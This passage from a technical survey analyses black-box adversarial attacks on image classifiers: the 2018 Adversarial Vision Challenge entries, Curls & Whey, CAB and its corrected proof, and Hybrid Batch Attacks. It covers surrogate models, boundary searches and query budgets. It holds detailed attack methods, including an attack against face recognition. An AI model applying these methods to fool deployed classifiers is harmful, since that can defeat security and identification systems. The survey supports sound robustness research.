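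DDN's speed helped in the contest because an attack had 900 seconds for a batch of ten images, and this one had to work through eleven surrogates. DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training, which attacks the model again at every training step. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation needed to fool a model trained with DDN was 0.82, compared with 0.12 for an undefended model and 0.58 for one trained with the PGD-based method of Madry and colleagues.

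### Why the winners credited their surrogates

Five of the eleven surrogates were trained normally, four were adversarially trained with DDN, and two were trained on adversarial examples made on other models. All were ResNet, ResNeXt or DenseNet models, three common families of image classifier. The notes to the winners' code, Rony and Hafemann's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), describe the robust models as part of the collection that gives the attack its directions. The subtitle of their conference talk, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Rony and Hafemann, 2018), was "Improving attack transferability with adversarially trained surrogate models" and didn't mention the boundary walk.

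Their evidence, in the chapter by Brendel and colleagues, is a pair of maps of the area around one image. Each map shows a flat slice through input space, coloured by the label the target gives each point, with a surrogate's gradient direction as the horizontal axis. The target in both maps is an adversarially trained DenseNet-161. The surrogate is a ResNet-101, with ordinary training in one map and adversarial training in the other. The target's boundary is much closer to the original image along the adversarially trained surrogate's gradient direction, which means that this surrogate's gradient is better aligned with the target's.

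One image and one target are weak evidence, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, the training method used by Petuum-CMU, another of the contest's winning teams. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the source and target models had the same architecture, and every attack used 20 steps and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.031, so only the training differed.

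| Target | Accuracy on clean images | After attack from an ordinary source | After attack from a robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's adversarial training | 85.5% | 84.4% | 66.0% (TRADES source) |
| TRADES | 88.6% | 87.6% | 70.1% (Madry source) |

Examples from the ordinary source lowered each target's accuracy by about one percentage point, while those from the robust source lowered it by 18 to 20. On MNIST the source made almost no difference, and the Madry model had 97.4% accuracy with either one.

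Both comparisons used robust targets, which suits the contest because the score depended on the five best defences. Neither shows that a robust surrogate works better against an ordinary model, which later work on Hybrid Batch Attacks examined. The winners combined ordinary and robust surrogates, so they didn't have to choose between the two types.

### The other leading entries

The leading teams combined surrogates and queries in quite different proportions. A dash in the table means the entry was not in the top three of that track.

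| Entry | Untargeted | Targeted | Surrogates | What the target's labels decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rony and Hafemann | 1st | 3rd | Eleven | The length along 22 directions, then each step of a Boundary Attack |
| Cheng and Dong | 2nd | – | One, supplied by the organisers | Each step of an evolutionary search |
| Petuum-CMU | 3rd | 1st | One (untargeted) or two (targeted), trained with TRADES | Which of three finished examples to keep |
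| Biased Boundary Attack | – | 2nd | Two, supplied by the organisers | Each step of a search guided by surrogate gradients |

Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong's entry is the closest to the simplest hybrid design, which starts a search from one transferred example. The example came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that the organisers had given to everyone. Like the Boundary Attack, the search makes random moves along the target's boundary, but each move needs only 300 random numbers. These form noise on a 10 × 10 pixel grid, which the attack stretches smoothly to 40 × 40 before filling the rest of the 64 × 64 image with zeros. This assumes that smooth noise works better and that changes to the main object matter most.

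The attack then moves the current image a fraction μ of the way towards the original, adds the noise, and rescales the perturbation so that the image stays that much closer to the original. It queries the target once with the result. If the target still misclassifies it, the attack accepts the move and increases the variance of the noise along the coordinates where recent moves have succeeded. It also adjusts μ to keep the success rate near one in five, raising μ when moves succeed more often and lowering it when they succeed less often.

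*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes a more developed version that doesn't use a surrogate. To stop a system recognising a face, it starts from random noise. Against SphereFace, a face-recognition model, it reduced the typical change to about 10 levels out of 255 after 1,000 queries, compared with 39 for the Boundary Attack. After 10,000 queries, the change was 1.5 levels, compared with 6.7 for the Boundary Attack. Most of that efficiency came from searching in fewer dimensions. Without the smaller search space, the change was still about 3.3 levels after 10,000 queries.

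Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, focused on the surrogate. TRADES trains a model on the sum of two terms, one for errors on clean images and one for how much the output can change within a small distance of each image. A weight sets the balance between them. In the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%. The team reported that surrogates transferred better when it balanced the two kinds of accuracy, but its account gives no figures.

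Its attack made three adversarial examples from each image, one each with PGD, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, and returned the one with the smallest perturbation that fooled the target. Checking them needs only three of the 1,000 queries. The attack did no line search on the target and no boundary walk afterwards, so each perturbation kept the size it had on the surrogate.

Yucheng Shi and Siyu Wang came fourth in both attack tracks. Their group, TJUMM, describes an iterative transfer attack followed by a method to "squeeze out redundant adversarial noises", so they too were shrinking the perturbations in transferred examples.

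### How much the walk contributed

As a group, the winning untargeted attacks were far better than the organisers' baselines, which included a shortened Boundary Attack and two plain transfer attacks. Brendel and colleagues found that, with 1,000 queries, the winning attacks came much closer than the baselines to gradient attacks with full access to the defended models. This shows that combining surrogates and queries can work within a tight query limit, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the two produced the improvement.

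The leaderboard in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists the top five scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293, without team names. If these are the final standings, the two entries that finished with a search on the target were nearly tied, with a typical change of just under 4 levels, and Petuum-CMU's perturbations were about a third larger than the winner's.

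That third can't be read as the value of polishing, because the entries differ in too many other ways. The winners used eleven surrogates, while Petuum-CMU used one. The winners also ran a line search to fit the length of each perturbation to the target before the Boundary Attack began, and that step alone could account for the gap. The HopSkipJump tests showed that the original Boundary Attack shrinks perturbations slowly, and in the contest it had fewer than 1,000 queries. Those tests started from noise, and a walk that starts close to the original image may behave differently. Still, most of the reduction in the winners' perturbation size probably came from the line search.

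Some attackers also had an advantage because they had entered the defence track. Petuum-CMU won that track with models trained with TRADES, and Rony and Hafemann came third with a model trained on DDN examples. The scoring formula did not exclude a team's own defence, so for each of these two teams, one target in five had the same kind of training as the team's surrogates.

The runner-up's result is better evidence for the value of the search. If the standings are right, Cheng and Dong nearly matched the winners with one publicly available surrogate, so a good search seems able to make up for a modest starting direction. It is unclear whether the search needed that start. Their published method makes a lot of progress when it starts from noise, though its 10 levels after 1,000 queries on faces is well above the contest's 4, and the contest's models were harder to fool. The tasks are too different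 for the gap between these figures to show how much the transferred start helped.

None of the teams reported the runs needed to tell how much the transferred example and the search each contributed. Those runs would compare the same search started from noise and from the transferred example, and the transferred example with and without the search. For the winning chain, the score after the line search but before the Boundary Attack would also be useful.

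The chain was weaker in the targeted track, where often none of the 22 directions led to the chosen label. A line in a random or slightly wrong direction will usually enter some other class, but it may never enter the chosen one. When this happened, Rony and Hafemann's final entry returned a training image of the target class. This counts as a success if the attacked model labels the image correctly, but the "perturbation" is then the difference between two unrelated photographs. A Boundary Attack could in principle have started from that image, but it would have had little chance of getting close to the original within 1,000 queries.

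Petuum-CMU won this track without a final step to shrink its perturbations. It used the averaged outputs of two robust surrogates. DeepFool probably contributed little, since it was designed for untargeted attacks. The Biased Boundary Attack came second with weaker surrogates, whose gradients only biased the search. Even the best targeted perturbations were substantially larger than the untargeted ones, and some contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza. With so few queries, starting from an example of the target class evidently mattered more than being able to shrink the perturbation.

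## Shrinking a transferred example: the Customized Adversarial Boundary attack

The team that came fourth in both attack tracks of the 2018 contest published its method in 2019 and replaced half of it in 2020. Both versions make an adversarial example with a source model's gradients and then use queries to shrink the perturbation. The later version, the Customized Adversarial Boundary attack (CAB), comes with a proof that a smaller starting perturbation leads to a smaller final one. If the proof holds for real attacks, that is a reason to start a boundary search from a transferred example instead of from noise.

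### Curls and Whey

The method in *Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) has two parts, Curls, named for its curling path, and Whey, named for the surplus noise it removes. Curls makes the transferred example. Its curling path should help it avoid peaks in the source model's loss that the target doesn't share. An ordinary iterative attack gains little from taking more and smaller steps, because its path soon settles into one smooth curve.

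Curls therefore follows two paths in each round. One climbs the source model's loss as usual. The other first descends, towards images that the source classifies correctly with more confidence, and starts climbing when the target model's loss begins to rise. Climbing from a different place may take the image across the target's boundary closer to the original image. If either path succeeds, a short binary search moves the result back towards the original.

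To know when to turn, Curls needs the target's loss, so the target must return confidence scores as well as a label.

Whey, the second part, needs only labels. It sorts the entries of the perturbation by size and halves all those that share the largest value. Whey keeps the change if the target still gives a wrong label, and otherwise undoes it and goes on to the next value. Starting with the largest entries shrinks the perturbation the most because ℓ2 size depends on squares. Halving a change of 8 levels takes 48 off the sum of squares, while halving a change of 2 levels takes off only 3. Whey then repeatedly sets a random 1% or so of the entries to zero, again keeping only the changes that still fool the target.

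On Tiny ImageNet, the attack spent 120 queries per image on Curls and 80 on Whey. On ImageNet, it spent 280 on Curls and 300 on Whey. Shi, Wang and Han measured what each part contributed on Tiny ImageNet, with Inception-ResNet v2 as the source and Inception-v3 as the target:

| Steps included | Median ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Curls without binary search | 1.31 |
| + binary search | 1.11 |
| + halving groups of entries | 0.94 |
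| + setting random entries to zero | 0.84 |

The plain iterative attack, I-FGSM, reached 1.33 on the same pair of models with 200 queries, so the two-path search alone was hardly better, though it may have used fewer queries. Nearly all the improvement came from the steps that shrink the perturbation.

Shi, Wang and Han describe smaller perturbations as a sign of stronger transferability, but a smaller perturbation is not the same as a higher transfer rate. Their attack fits each example to one target, and they did not test the finished examples on any other model.

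For targeted attacks, the method also uses a photograph of the chosen class. It blends the photograph with the original image and uses a binary search to find roughly the smallest share of the photograph that still gets the chosen label. It then uses the source model's gradient at that blend to decide the first step away from the original. Plain iterative attacks almost never reached the chosen class. Their median distances on Tiny ImageNet were around 80, out of a possible 111 between any two images.

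Whey is limited because it can only reduce or delete entries of the perturbation. A perturbation that points in a poor direction may need larger changes in some places before it can have smaller ones elsewhere.

### How CAB draws its noise

In 2020, Shi, Han and Tian, in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, kept Curls and replaced Whey with a modified Boundary Attack. The original Boundary Attack draws noise with the same variance for every colour value. CAB adapts the noise to the image by using the current perturbation, z, and the queries that have failed:

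- **Variance.** The standard deviation of the noise at each colour value is proportional to the size of z there. A value that has already changed a lot gets large random changes, and one that has barely changed gets small ones.
- **Mask.** Only the 20% of colour values with the largest entries in z change at all.
- **Mean.** After a failure, the next noise centres on the opposite of the average failed noise. A success clears the record.
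- **Step length.** The random step and the step towards the original both become 1% shorter after each success.

The case for unequal variance starts from the size of the perturbation after one step:

‖z_new‖² = α²‖z‖² + 2αδ(z·β) + δ²

In this formula, β is the direction of the noise, with length 1, δ is the length of the random step, and α is a number just below 1 that accounts for the step towards the original. The random draw affects only z·β, which is most negative when the noise points straight back to the original image. Concentrating the noise where z is large makes z·β larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative, and the attack can discard outward-pointing draws without querying the target.

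Shi, Han and Tian conclude that proportional noise gives the largest expected reduction, but their argument doesn't establish that. For a perturbation with two entries, 3 and 1, the average cosine of the angle between an inward draw and the direct path back to the original image is 0.64 with equal noise, 0.80 with proportional noise, and 0.95 with all the noise in the larger entry. By this measure the best attack would change a single colour value, which would be a hopeless way to search an image, because the measure doesn't include whether the target stays fooled. Proportional noise is a reasonable compromise, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

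The formula also leaves out a projection. After each sideways step, the published Boundary Attack projects the result back onto a sphere around the original, which removes the inward movement that unequal variance is supposed to increase.

The shifted mean has a simpler justification. Near a flat boundary, noise that sends the image back to the correct label has a component pointing across the boundary, so the opposite noise should lead deeper into the wrong region. A single failure doesn't show this direction well, because most of its noise is unrelated to the boundary. When the attack averages many failures, the unrelated parts tend to cancel and the common component remains. CAB gets this information from queries it has already made, whereas HopSkipJump sends extra batches of queries to get similar information.

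The schedule for the step lengths is less convincing. The steps shrink to 37% of their initial values after 100 successes, and they never grow. A run of failures doesn't shorten them, even though it suggests that they are too long. Shi, Han and Tian present their schedule as an improvement on the Boundary Attack's constant steps, but Brendel and colleagues made both steps proportional to the current distance and adjusted them during the run. If the comparisons used a version with constant steps, they understate what the published Boundary Attack can do.

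The experiments support the change in variance. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, the new variance alone reduced the median perturbation from 0.496 to 0.314, about 80% of the total reduction. Adding the step schedule brought it to 0.293, adding the failed queries instead brought it to 0.304, and adding both brought it to 0.269. The test has no separate result for the mask.

The means are much larger than the medians. In the same test, the mean perturbation fell from 2.066 to 1.202, still more than four times the final median. A minority of images evidently kept very large perturbations, either because their transferred starting points were poor or because the images were hard to attack.

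### The proof that smaller starts end smaller

Proposition 1 in the CAB paper concerns the expected size of the perturbation after one more query. It uses ideas from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, who studied how often random noise of a given size changes a classifier's label. Let ρ(a) be the share of all points at distance a from the original image that the target misclassifies. Shi, Han and Tian assume that ρ(a) rises with distance, and that the next candidate is equally likely to have any size up to the current size, λ. (They first set the lower end of this range at the smallest adversarial perturbation, then replace it with zero.) Their formula for the expected size is

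E(λ) = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ a·ρ(a) da

and the proposition states that E(λ) is larger for a larger λ.

The formula is wrong because it multiplies each candidate's size by its chance of success, so a failed candidate adds zero to the average. The attack keeps its old example after a failure, so the size stays at λ.

Suppose the current size is 10 and every candidate has a 1% chance of success. The printed formula gives an expected size of 0.05, which wrongly implies that the attack removes nearly all of the perturbation. The correct figure is 9.95, because the size stays at 10 in 99% of cases and averages 5 in the rest.

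Leaving the size at λ after a failure gives

E(λ) = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ [ a·ρ(a) + λ·(1 − ρ(a)) ] da

and the derivative of this with respect to λ is

dE/dλ = 1 − (1/λ²) ∫₀^λ a·ρ(a) da

Since ρ(a) is a probability, it is at most 1, so the integral is at most λ²/2 and the derivative is at least 1/2. The proposition therefore still holds after the correction, and it is more general because the new proof works whether or not ρ(a) rises with distance. The derivative is also at most 1, so if one start is larger than another by 1, its expected size after a query is larger by between 0.5 and 1.

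An attack makes hundreds of queries, and Shi, Han and Tian extend the result to all of them by pointing out that each step depends only on the current example. That isn't quite enough, because knowing which average is smaller after one query doesn't settle which will be smaller after two. A stronger statement fills the gap. For any size t below λ, the chance of ending at or below t after one query is

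(1/λ) ∫₀^t ρ(a) da

which falls as λ grows. Whatever threshold t one chooses, the search with the smaller start is at least as likely to get below it. The random outcomes of the two searches can then be matched so that the smaller perturbation never overtakes the larger one. The same matching works at the next query and every later one, so the result holds for any number of queries.

The proposition gives only the order of the expected sizes, and the difference between them may become too small to matter. With a 1% chance of success at every size, each query lowers the expected size by half a percent. Two searches that start at 10 and 5 then differ in expected size by about 1.1 after 300 queries and by 0.0002 after 2,000. So even if the proposition holds, a good start may only save queries.

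### Distance without direction

The notation ρ(a) reflects the key assumption that a candidate's chance of success depends only on its distance from the original. Two candidates at the same distance are then equally likely to succeed, whatever direction each lies in.

A flat boundary is enough to show the problem. Put it at a distance of 1 from the original image and compare two starts:

| Start | Initial size | Angle from the shortest path | Size after shrinking along its own line |
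|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 20° | 1.06 |
| B | 2.5 | 65° | 2.37 |

B starts smaller but ends more than twice as large. A search that can also change direction would eventually bring both to the same point on this boundary, but B has much further to go. On a curved boundary, the two might get stuck in different places.

In real models, direction matters far more than in this example. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of colour values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to other classifiers whose boundaries are not too curved, and put the factor at about 400 for ImageNet. They also tested a related prediction about the size of perturbations confined to a random part of the input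 space. On two deep ImageNet networks, the perturbations were on average within 4% of the predicted size, even when the search could use only 1% of the dimensions.

These results make ρ(a) almost exactly zero at the perturbation sizes CAB works with. In one of its tests on Tiny ImageNet, the median starting perturbation has size 0.510, while an attack with full access to the target needs only 0.076. If the boundary is flat, a random perturbation of size 0.510 crosses it only when the cosine of its angle to the shortest path is at least 0.149. That is more than 16 times the typical cosine for a random direction, so almost no random perturbation would cross, and the corrected formula therefore predicts no progress.

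Yet CAB roughly halved the perturbation in that test. It could do so because its candidates are close to the current example and keep most of that example's direction, which the gradient attack supplied, whereas random points on a sphere would not. The proposition is valid for its own model of a search, but that model leaves out this direction, which is the main thing a transferred start provides.

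### Results after 300 queries

Shi, Han and Tian used Curls to make transferred examples, then compared five ways of shrinking those same examples, each with 300 queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbation for two pairs of models, one pair on each dataset.

| Method | Inception-v3 to ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 to ResNet-101, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred start | 0.510 | 6.050 |
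| Boundary Attack | 0.384 | 5.395 |
| Whey | 0.360 | 5.149 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 0.308 | 4.776 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.269 | 4.112 |
| CAB | 0.263 | 3.982 |
| Curls on the target itself, no further search | 0.076 | 0.325 |

CAB removed 48% of the perturbation in the first case and 34% in the second, compared with 25% and 11% for the Boundary Attack. It also had the smallest median on all 24 pairs of different models in the paper. Its lead over the evolutionary search, a relative of the contest's second-place entry, is small in both columns. Whey beat the Boundary Attack even though it can only reduce the perturbation's entries, which suggests that 300 queries are too few for an unguided boundary walk to change the perturbation's direction much.

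The 300 queries don't include those that Curls makes. Curls also uses the target's scores, so the full chain needs more queries and more information than the label-only search alone.

The last row shows how much of the perturbation is still surplus. When Curls had ResNet-18's own gradients, it fooled that model with a median perturbation size of 0.076. The transferred example needed 0.510, almost seven times as much, and CAB reduced this to 3.5 times. For ResNet-101, the transferred perturbation was 19 times as large as the one made on the model itself, and CAB reduced this to 12 times. Small perturbations can therefore fool the target models, but the transferred perturbation points in a poor direction for reaching the nearby boundary.

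A rough calculation shows how far off the starting directions are. Curls has already shortened each example along its own line, so most of the remaining gap should come from direction. If the boundary were flat and the whole gap came from direction, the Inception-v3 perturbation would start about 81 degrees off ResNet-18's shortest path, and CAB would turn it to about 73 degrees. The VGG-19 perturbation would start at 87 degrees and end at 85. These angles come from medians over many images, so they are only indicative.

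An angle of 81 degrees has a cosine about 16 times that of a typical random direction. For the VGG-19 start, the factor is about 21. A transferred start is therefore far better than noise but far worse than a direct attack. After 300 queries, CAB had closed 57% of the gap between the transferred and the direct perturbation in the first column and 36% in the second.

The search shrinks the perturbation less when the starting example is already well aligned. Starting from examples made on ResNet-18 itself, CAB reduced the perturbation from 0.076 to 0.058, and the Boundary Attack reduced it to 0.059. On ResNet-101, the Boundary Attack did slightly better than CAB, reducing the perturbation from 0.325 to 0.279, compared with 0.290 for CAB. Shi, Han and Tian attribute this to the small size of the noise, for which equal variance works better. Because both attacks found smaller perturbations, 0.076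 and 0.325 were not the minimum, so the true surplus in the transferred examples is larger still.

### Did the start make the difference?

The full results allow a partial check of the proposition, because three source models attacked each of eight targets. Comparing the sources in pairs for each target gives 24 comparisons. With CAB, the source with the smaller starting perturbation also had the smaller final perturbation in 21 of them. In the other three, the starting perturbations differed by less than 9%.

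ResNet-101 shows the pattern:

| Source model | Transferred start | After CAB |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.777 | 2.294 |
| SENet-154 | 3.013 | 2.287 |
| VGG-19 | 6.050 | 3.982 |

This agrees with the proposition, but it doesn't show that size was the cause. When a source's gradients align badly with the target's, its examples need larger perturbations, and those perturbations also point in worse directions. Either the size or the direction could explain VGG-19's larger final perturbation. Separating the two would require lengthening one transferred example's perturbation without changing its direction, then running the same search from both versions. A binary search would undo the lengthening in a few queries, which suggests that size alone matters little.

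The CAB paper also reports runs that start from random noise, but on other datasets. The researchers added uniform noise to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the target model misclassified them, then gave each search 300 queries.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 5.866 | 8.429 |
| Boundary Attack | 4.147 | 6.689 |
| Evolutionary search | 3.445 | 5.812 |
| CAB | 3.163 | 5.414 |

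Starting from noise, CAB removed 46% of the perturbation on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10, about the same proportions as from the two transferred starts. If both kinds of start also shrank by the same proportion on a single dataset, a transferred example that began with a smaller perturbation would still be smaller by the same proportion after 300 queries. The paper's results can't establish this, because no dataset has both kinds of start and the images, networks and numbers of classes all differ. Running CAB from noise on the Tiny ImageNet images would have allowed a direct comparison.

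Three hundred queries is also early in a boundary search, so a starting point that matters then may not matter later. Shi, Han and Tian ran longer tests, with up to 4,000 queries, and CAB stayed ahead of the other searches throughout. But all of these runs started from the outputs of three gradient-based transfer attacks, so they don't show whether a gradient-made start still helps after more queries.

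The same group later developed a successor to CAB, the Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) again lists the "monotonicity of noise compression" among its theoretical results. The code from Shi and colleagues lets users combine different transfer attacks with different label-only searches.

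Later evidence from a different attack is less favourable to a fixed order. Ma and colleagues ran their ray search against the ImageNet model Inception-v4 with two kinds of start, one from PGD on a surrogate and one from the best of 100 random directions. After 2,000 queries, the PGD start gave a much smaller mean ℓ2 perturbation (12.2 against 18.1), but after 10,000 it gave a larger one (4.5 against 4.0). Against a vision transformer, the PGD start stayed slightly ahead. Both versions also used surrogate gradients during the search, so this is not a test of CAB, but one would expect such a reversal if direction matters as well as distance.

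More recently, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that existing label-only attacks "overlook the critical role of initialization". They separately assess a starting direction's distance to the boundary and its angle to the target's gradient signs.

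## Hybrid Batch Attacks: the same search with and without a gradient-made start

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) ran the same search twice on each image, once from the original image and once from an adversarial example that PGD had made on surrogates. The CAB experiments did not include this comparison. The PGD start cut queries by up to four fifths against ordinary models, but it made almost no difference against robust models until the researchers changed the surrogates.

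Suya and colleagues used two searches, both score-based. They expected better starting points to help label-only attacks too, because the idea doesn't depend on the kind of search, but they did not test this.

The result doesn't carry over directly to a boundary search, which has to start from an image with a wrong label. A score-based search can start from an image that the target still classifies correctly, because a change in the scores shows whether a step has helped. These experiments are interesting mainly for the PGD examples that failed to fool the target, and a label-only attacker would have to enlarge such a perturbation until the label changed, as the winners of the 2018 contest did with their line search. The experiments also count queries within a fixed budget, so they can't show whether a good start leads to a smaller perturbation.

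### How the attack works

For each original image, the attack goes through these steps:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD on several surrogates at once, using the sum of their losses. The result is a candidate.
2. Send the candidate to the target. If it succeeds, the image has cost one query, and the attack moves on to the next image.
3. If it fails, start a score-based search from the candidate.
4. Add the images from that search, with the target's labels, to the surrogates' training data, and retrain the surrogates from time to time.

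The search starts from the candidate, but the perturbation budget stays centred on the original image. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255, a colour value that starts at 100 must stay between about 87 and 113. If PGD has raised it to 113, the search can lower it but can't raise it further. If the budget were centred on the candidate, the search could raise the value to about 126, a total change of twice the permitted amount.

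Suya and colleagues used two searches, NES and AutoZOOM. NES (natural evolution strategies) sends N noisy copies of the current image to the target and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = (1/N) Σ [ f(x + σuᵢ) / σ ] · uᵢ

where uᵢ is random noise, σ is a small number and f is the target's confidence in the chosen class. Noise that produces a higher confidence counts for more in the average. NES then takes an ordinary PGD step with this estimate in place of the true gradient. AutoZOOM uses the difference f(x + σu) − f(x) instead, which takes only two queries per step. It normally tries to reduce the perturbation's ℓ2 size as well, but Suya and colleagues removed that part and kept the image within an ℓ∞ budget.

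"Hybrid Batch Attacks" used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Against ordinary models, the attacks aimed for the class to which the target model gave the lowest probability, which should be the hardest to reach. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets. Each search on MNIST and CIFAR-10 could use up to 4,000 queries. The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries for ImageNet, but the average query counts it reports are well above that, so the real limit must have been higher.

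On CIFAR-10, attacks made with groups of three surrogates transferred more than 60% of the time, compared with 53% for the best single surrogate. On MNIST, the rates were about 60% and 35%.

### How much a better start saved

The main measure is the total number of queries, including those used on images where the attack failed, divided by the number of successes. The table shows this measure for all images and separately for those whose PGD candidate did not transfer.

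| Target and search | Direct transfers | All images, original start | All images, hybrid | Non-transferring images, original start | Non-transferring images, candidate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 3,248 | 770 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 8,254 | 3,376 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 2,143 | 781 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 1,632 | 934 |
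| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 45,166 | 31,174 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |

The last two columns show the effect of the starting point most clearly because they exclude images that needed no search. In every row, starting from a failed candidate took fewer queries than starting from the original image. The reduction was 76% on MNIST with AutoZOOM, 43% to 64% on CIFAR-10, and 21% to 31% on ImageNet.

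These figures give a rough split of the reduction in queries between direct transfers and better starts. Suppose an attacker checks every candidate for direct transfer but starts all the searches from the original images. If AutoZOOM can solve every image that transfers, this attacker needs about 1,000 queries per success on MNIST. Direct transfers then account for the drop from 1,610 queries to about 1,000, and better starts account for the further drop to 282. By the same calculation, better starts account for a little under half of the reduction on CIFAR-10 with AutoZOOM and about nine tenths of it on ImageNet with NES, where almost no candidates transferred.

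Direct transfers also tend to happen on images that were easy to attack anyway. When AutoZOOM started from the original MNIST images, it needed twice as many queries per success on the non-transferring images as on all images together. On the same assumption, a direct transfer saved fewer than 900 queries on average, while starting from a PGD candidate that failed to transfer saved about 2,500 per success.

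Starting from the candidate also made more attacks succeed. AutoZOOM's failure rate on MNIST fell from 8.7% to 1.1%, and NES's from 22.5% to 10.8%.

The original image was sometimes a better start than the candidate, but on MNIST this happened for at most 28 of the 1,000 images. These must all be among the roughly 372 images whose candidates did not transfer, since a direct transfer uses only one query and no search can use fewer. So even when a candidate failed to transfer, it was at least as good a start as the original image more than 90% of the time.

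The experiment compares starting from the candidate only with starting from the original image. Without other starts within the budget, such as a random point at the same distance, it can't separate the value of the surrogates' gradients from the value of starting somewhere other than the original. In a targeted attack on the least likely class, though, a random point would probably not help much.

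Some of the same researchers later used the idea to test another team's results. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) compared three score-based attacks that all had access to four surrogates. The Square Attack, which changes random square patches and doesn't use surrogates, needed 2,317 queries on average. A method that used surrogate gradients during the search needed 1,242. Trying a transfer attack first, then running the Square Attack on the images that had not transferred, needed 117 and succeeded on every image. The comparison doesn't list direct transfers separately, so most of that saving may come from images that needed no search.

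### Attacking the cheapest images first

"Batch" in the title refers to an attacker who has many images and needs to succeed on only some of them. The number of queries needed varies so much between images that the order in which they are attacked matters a great deal. Among the ImageNet images that did not transfer, the tenth that needed the fewest queries took NES 1,522 each, about a tenth of the average.

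Before sending any queries, the attacker can rank the candidates by how many surrogates they fool and how few PGD steps they took. After querying each candidate once, the attacker can rank the failures by how close their scores are to success. The table shows how many queries this saved when the attacker wanted ten successes from 1,000 images against a robust CIFAR-10 model.

| Order of attack | Queries for ten successes |
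|---|---|
| Finish each image before starting the next, in random order | 24,054 |
| Try all the candidates first, in random order | 101 |
| Try all the candidates first, easiest on the surrogates first | 20 |

Nearly all the reduction in queries comes from trying every candidate before starting any search. This step needs no ranking and works just as well for a label-only attacker. Ranking matters more once the direct transfers run out. Finding ten more successes then took 26,336 queries in random order, 3,465 when candidates were ranked by PGD steps, and 1,248 when they were ranked by the target's scores, which a label-only attacker can't use.

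On ImageNet, the scores also predicted the number of queries a search would need better when it started from a candidate than when it started from an original image. To get ten successes out of 100 images, searching from the originals in order of score took 39% fewer queries than searching in random order. The full strategy, which checked for direct transfers and then ranked the failed candidates, took 72% fewer.

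### Retraining the surrogates

Suya and colleagues also expected the queries from each search to improve the surrogates. Each query gives the attacker an image labeled by the target, and images near the target's boundary should be especially informative. They kept only the images from steps along the estimated gradient, leaving out the random probes, and retrained the surrogates after every 50 images on MNIST and every 100 on CIFAR-10. They didn't try this on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

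| Ordinary target and search | Transfer rate before | Transfer rate after | Queries per success, fixed surrogates | Queries per success, retrained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 74.7% | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST, NES | 60.6% | 76.9% | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 19.7% | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 65.6% | 40.7% | 340 | 427 |

Retraining cut the number of queries by about a third on MNIST but raised it on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that the images from a search are too similar to one another to train a good CIFAR-10 model, whereas MNIST models can learn from unusual examples.

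The training data may have been part of the problem. CIFAR-10's full training set has 50,000 images, but retraining started with only the 1,000 original images and added many near-copies of them, so a surrogate could easily lose some of what it had learned. Suya and colleagues suggested mixing in more ordinary images or leaving some surrogates unchanged, but did not test either.

Retraining also made the MNIST surrogates harder to fool. After they were retrained on images from NES searches on the robust MNIST model, the share of PGD attacks that fooled all of them fell from 96.6% to 25.2%. This makes sense because training on perturbed images is close to adversarial training. Transfer to the robust MNIST model rose only from 3.4% to 4.8%.

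### Surrogate gradients as a guide

The remaining hypothesis was that a surrogate's gradient could help steer the search on the target. Suya and colleagues recorded gradients along the path of PGD attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and found that the surrog
 gradients were almost at right angles to the target's. They concluded that simply combining the two would not work and did not pursue the idea further.

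That is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since they measured the gradients but did not run a search that used them. They report only that the cosine was close to zero, and a small cosine can still be useful in a space with thousands of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a cosine of 0.1 would be more than five times what a random direction typically gives.

The same surrogates' PGD examples transferred more than 60% of the time, so the surrogates clearly contained some useful information about direction. A single gradient is noisy, but PGD combines 100 gradients from three models, which should cancel much of the noise. Later attacks did use surrogate gradients successfully during the search.

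### Why the method failed on robust models

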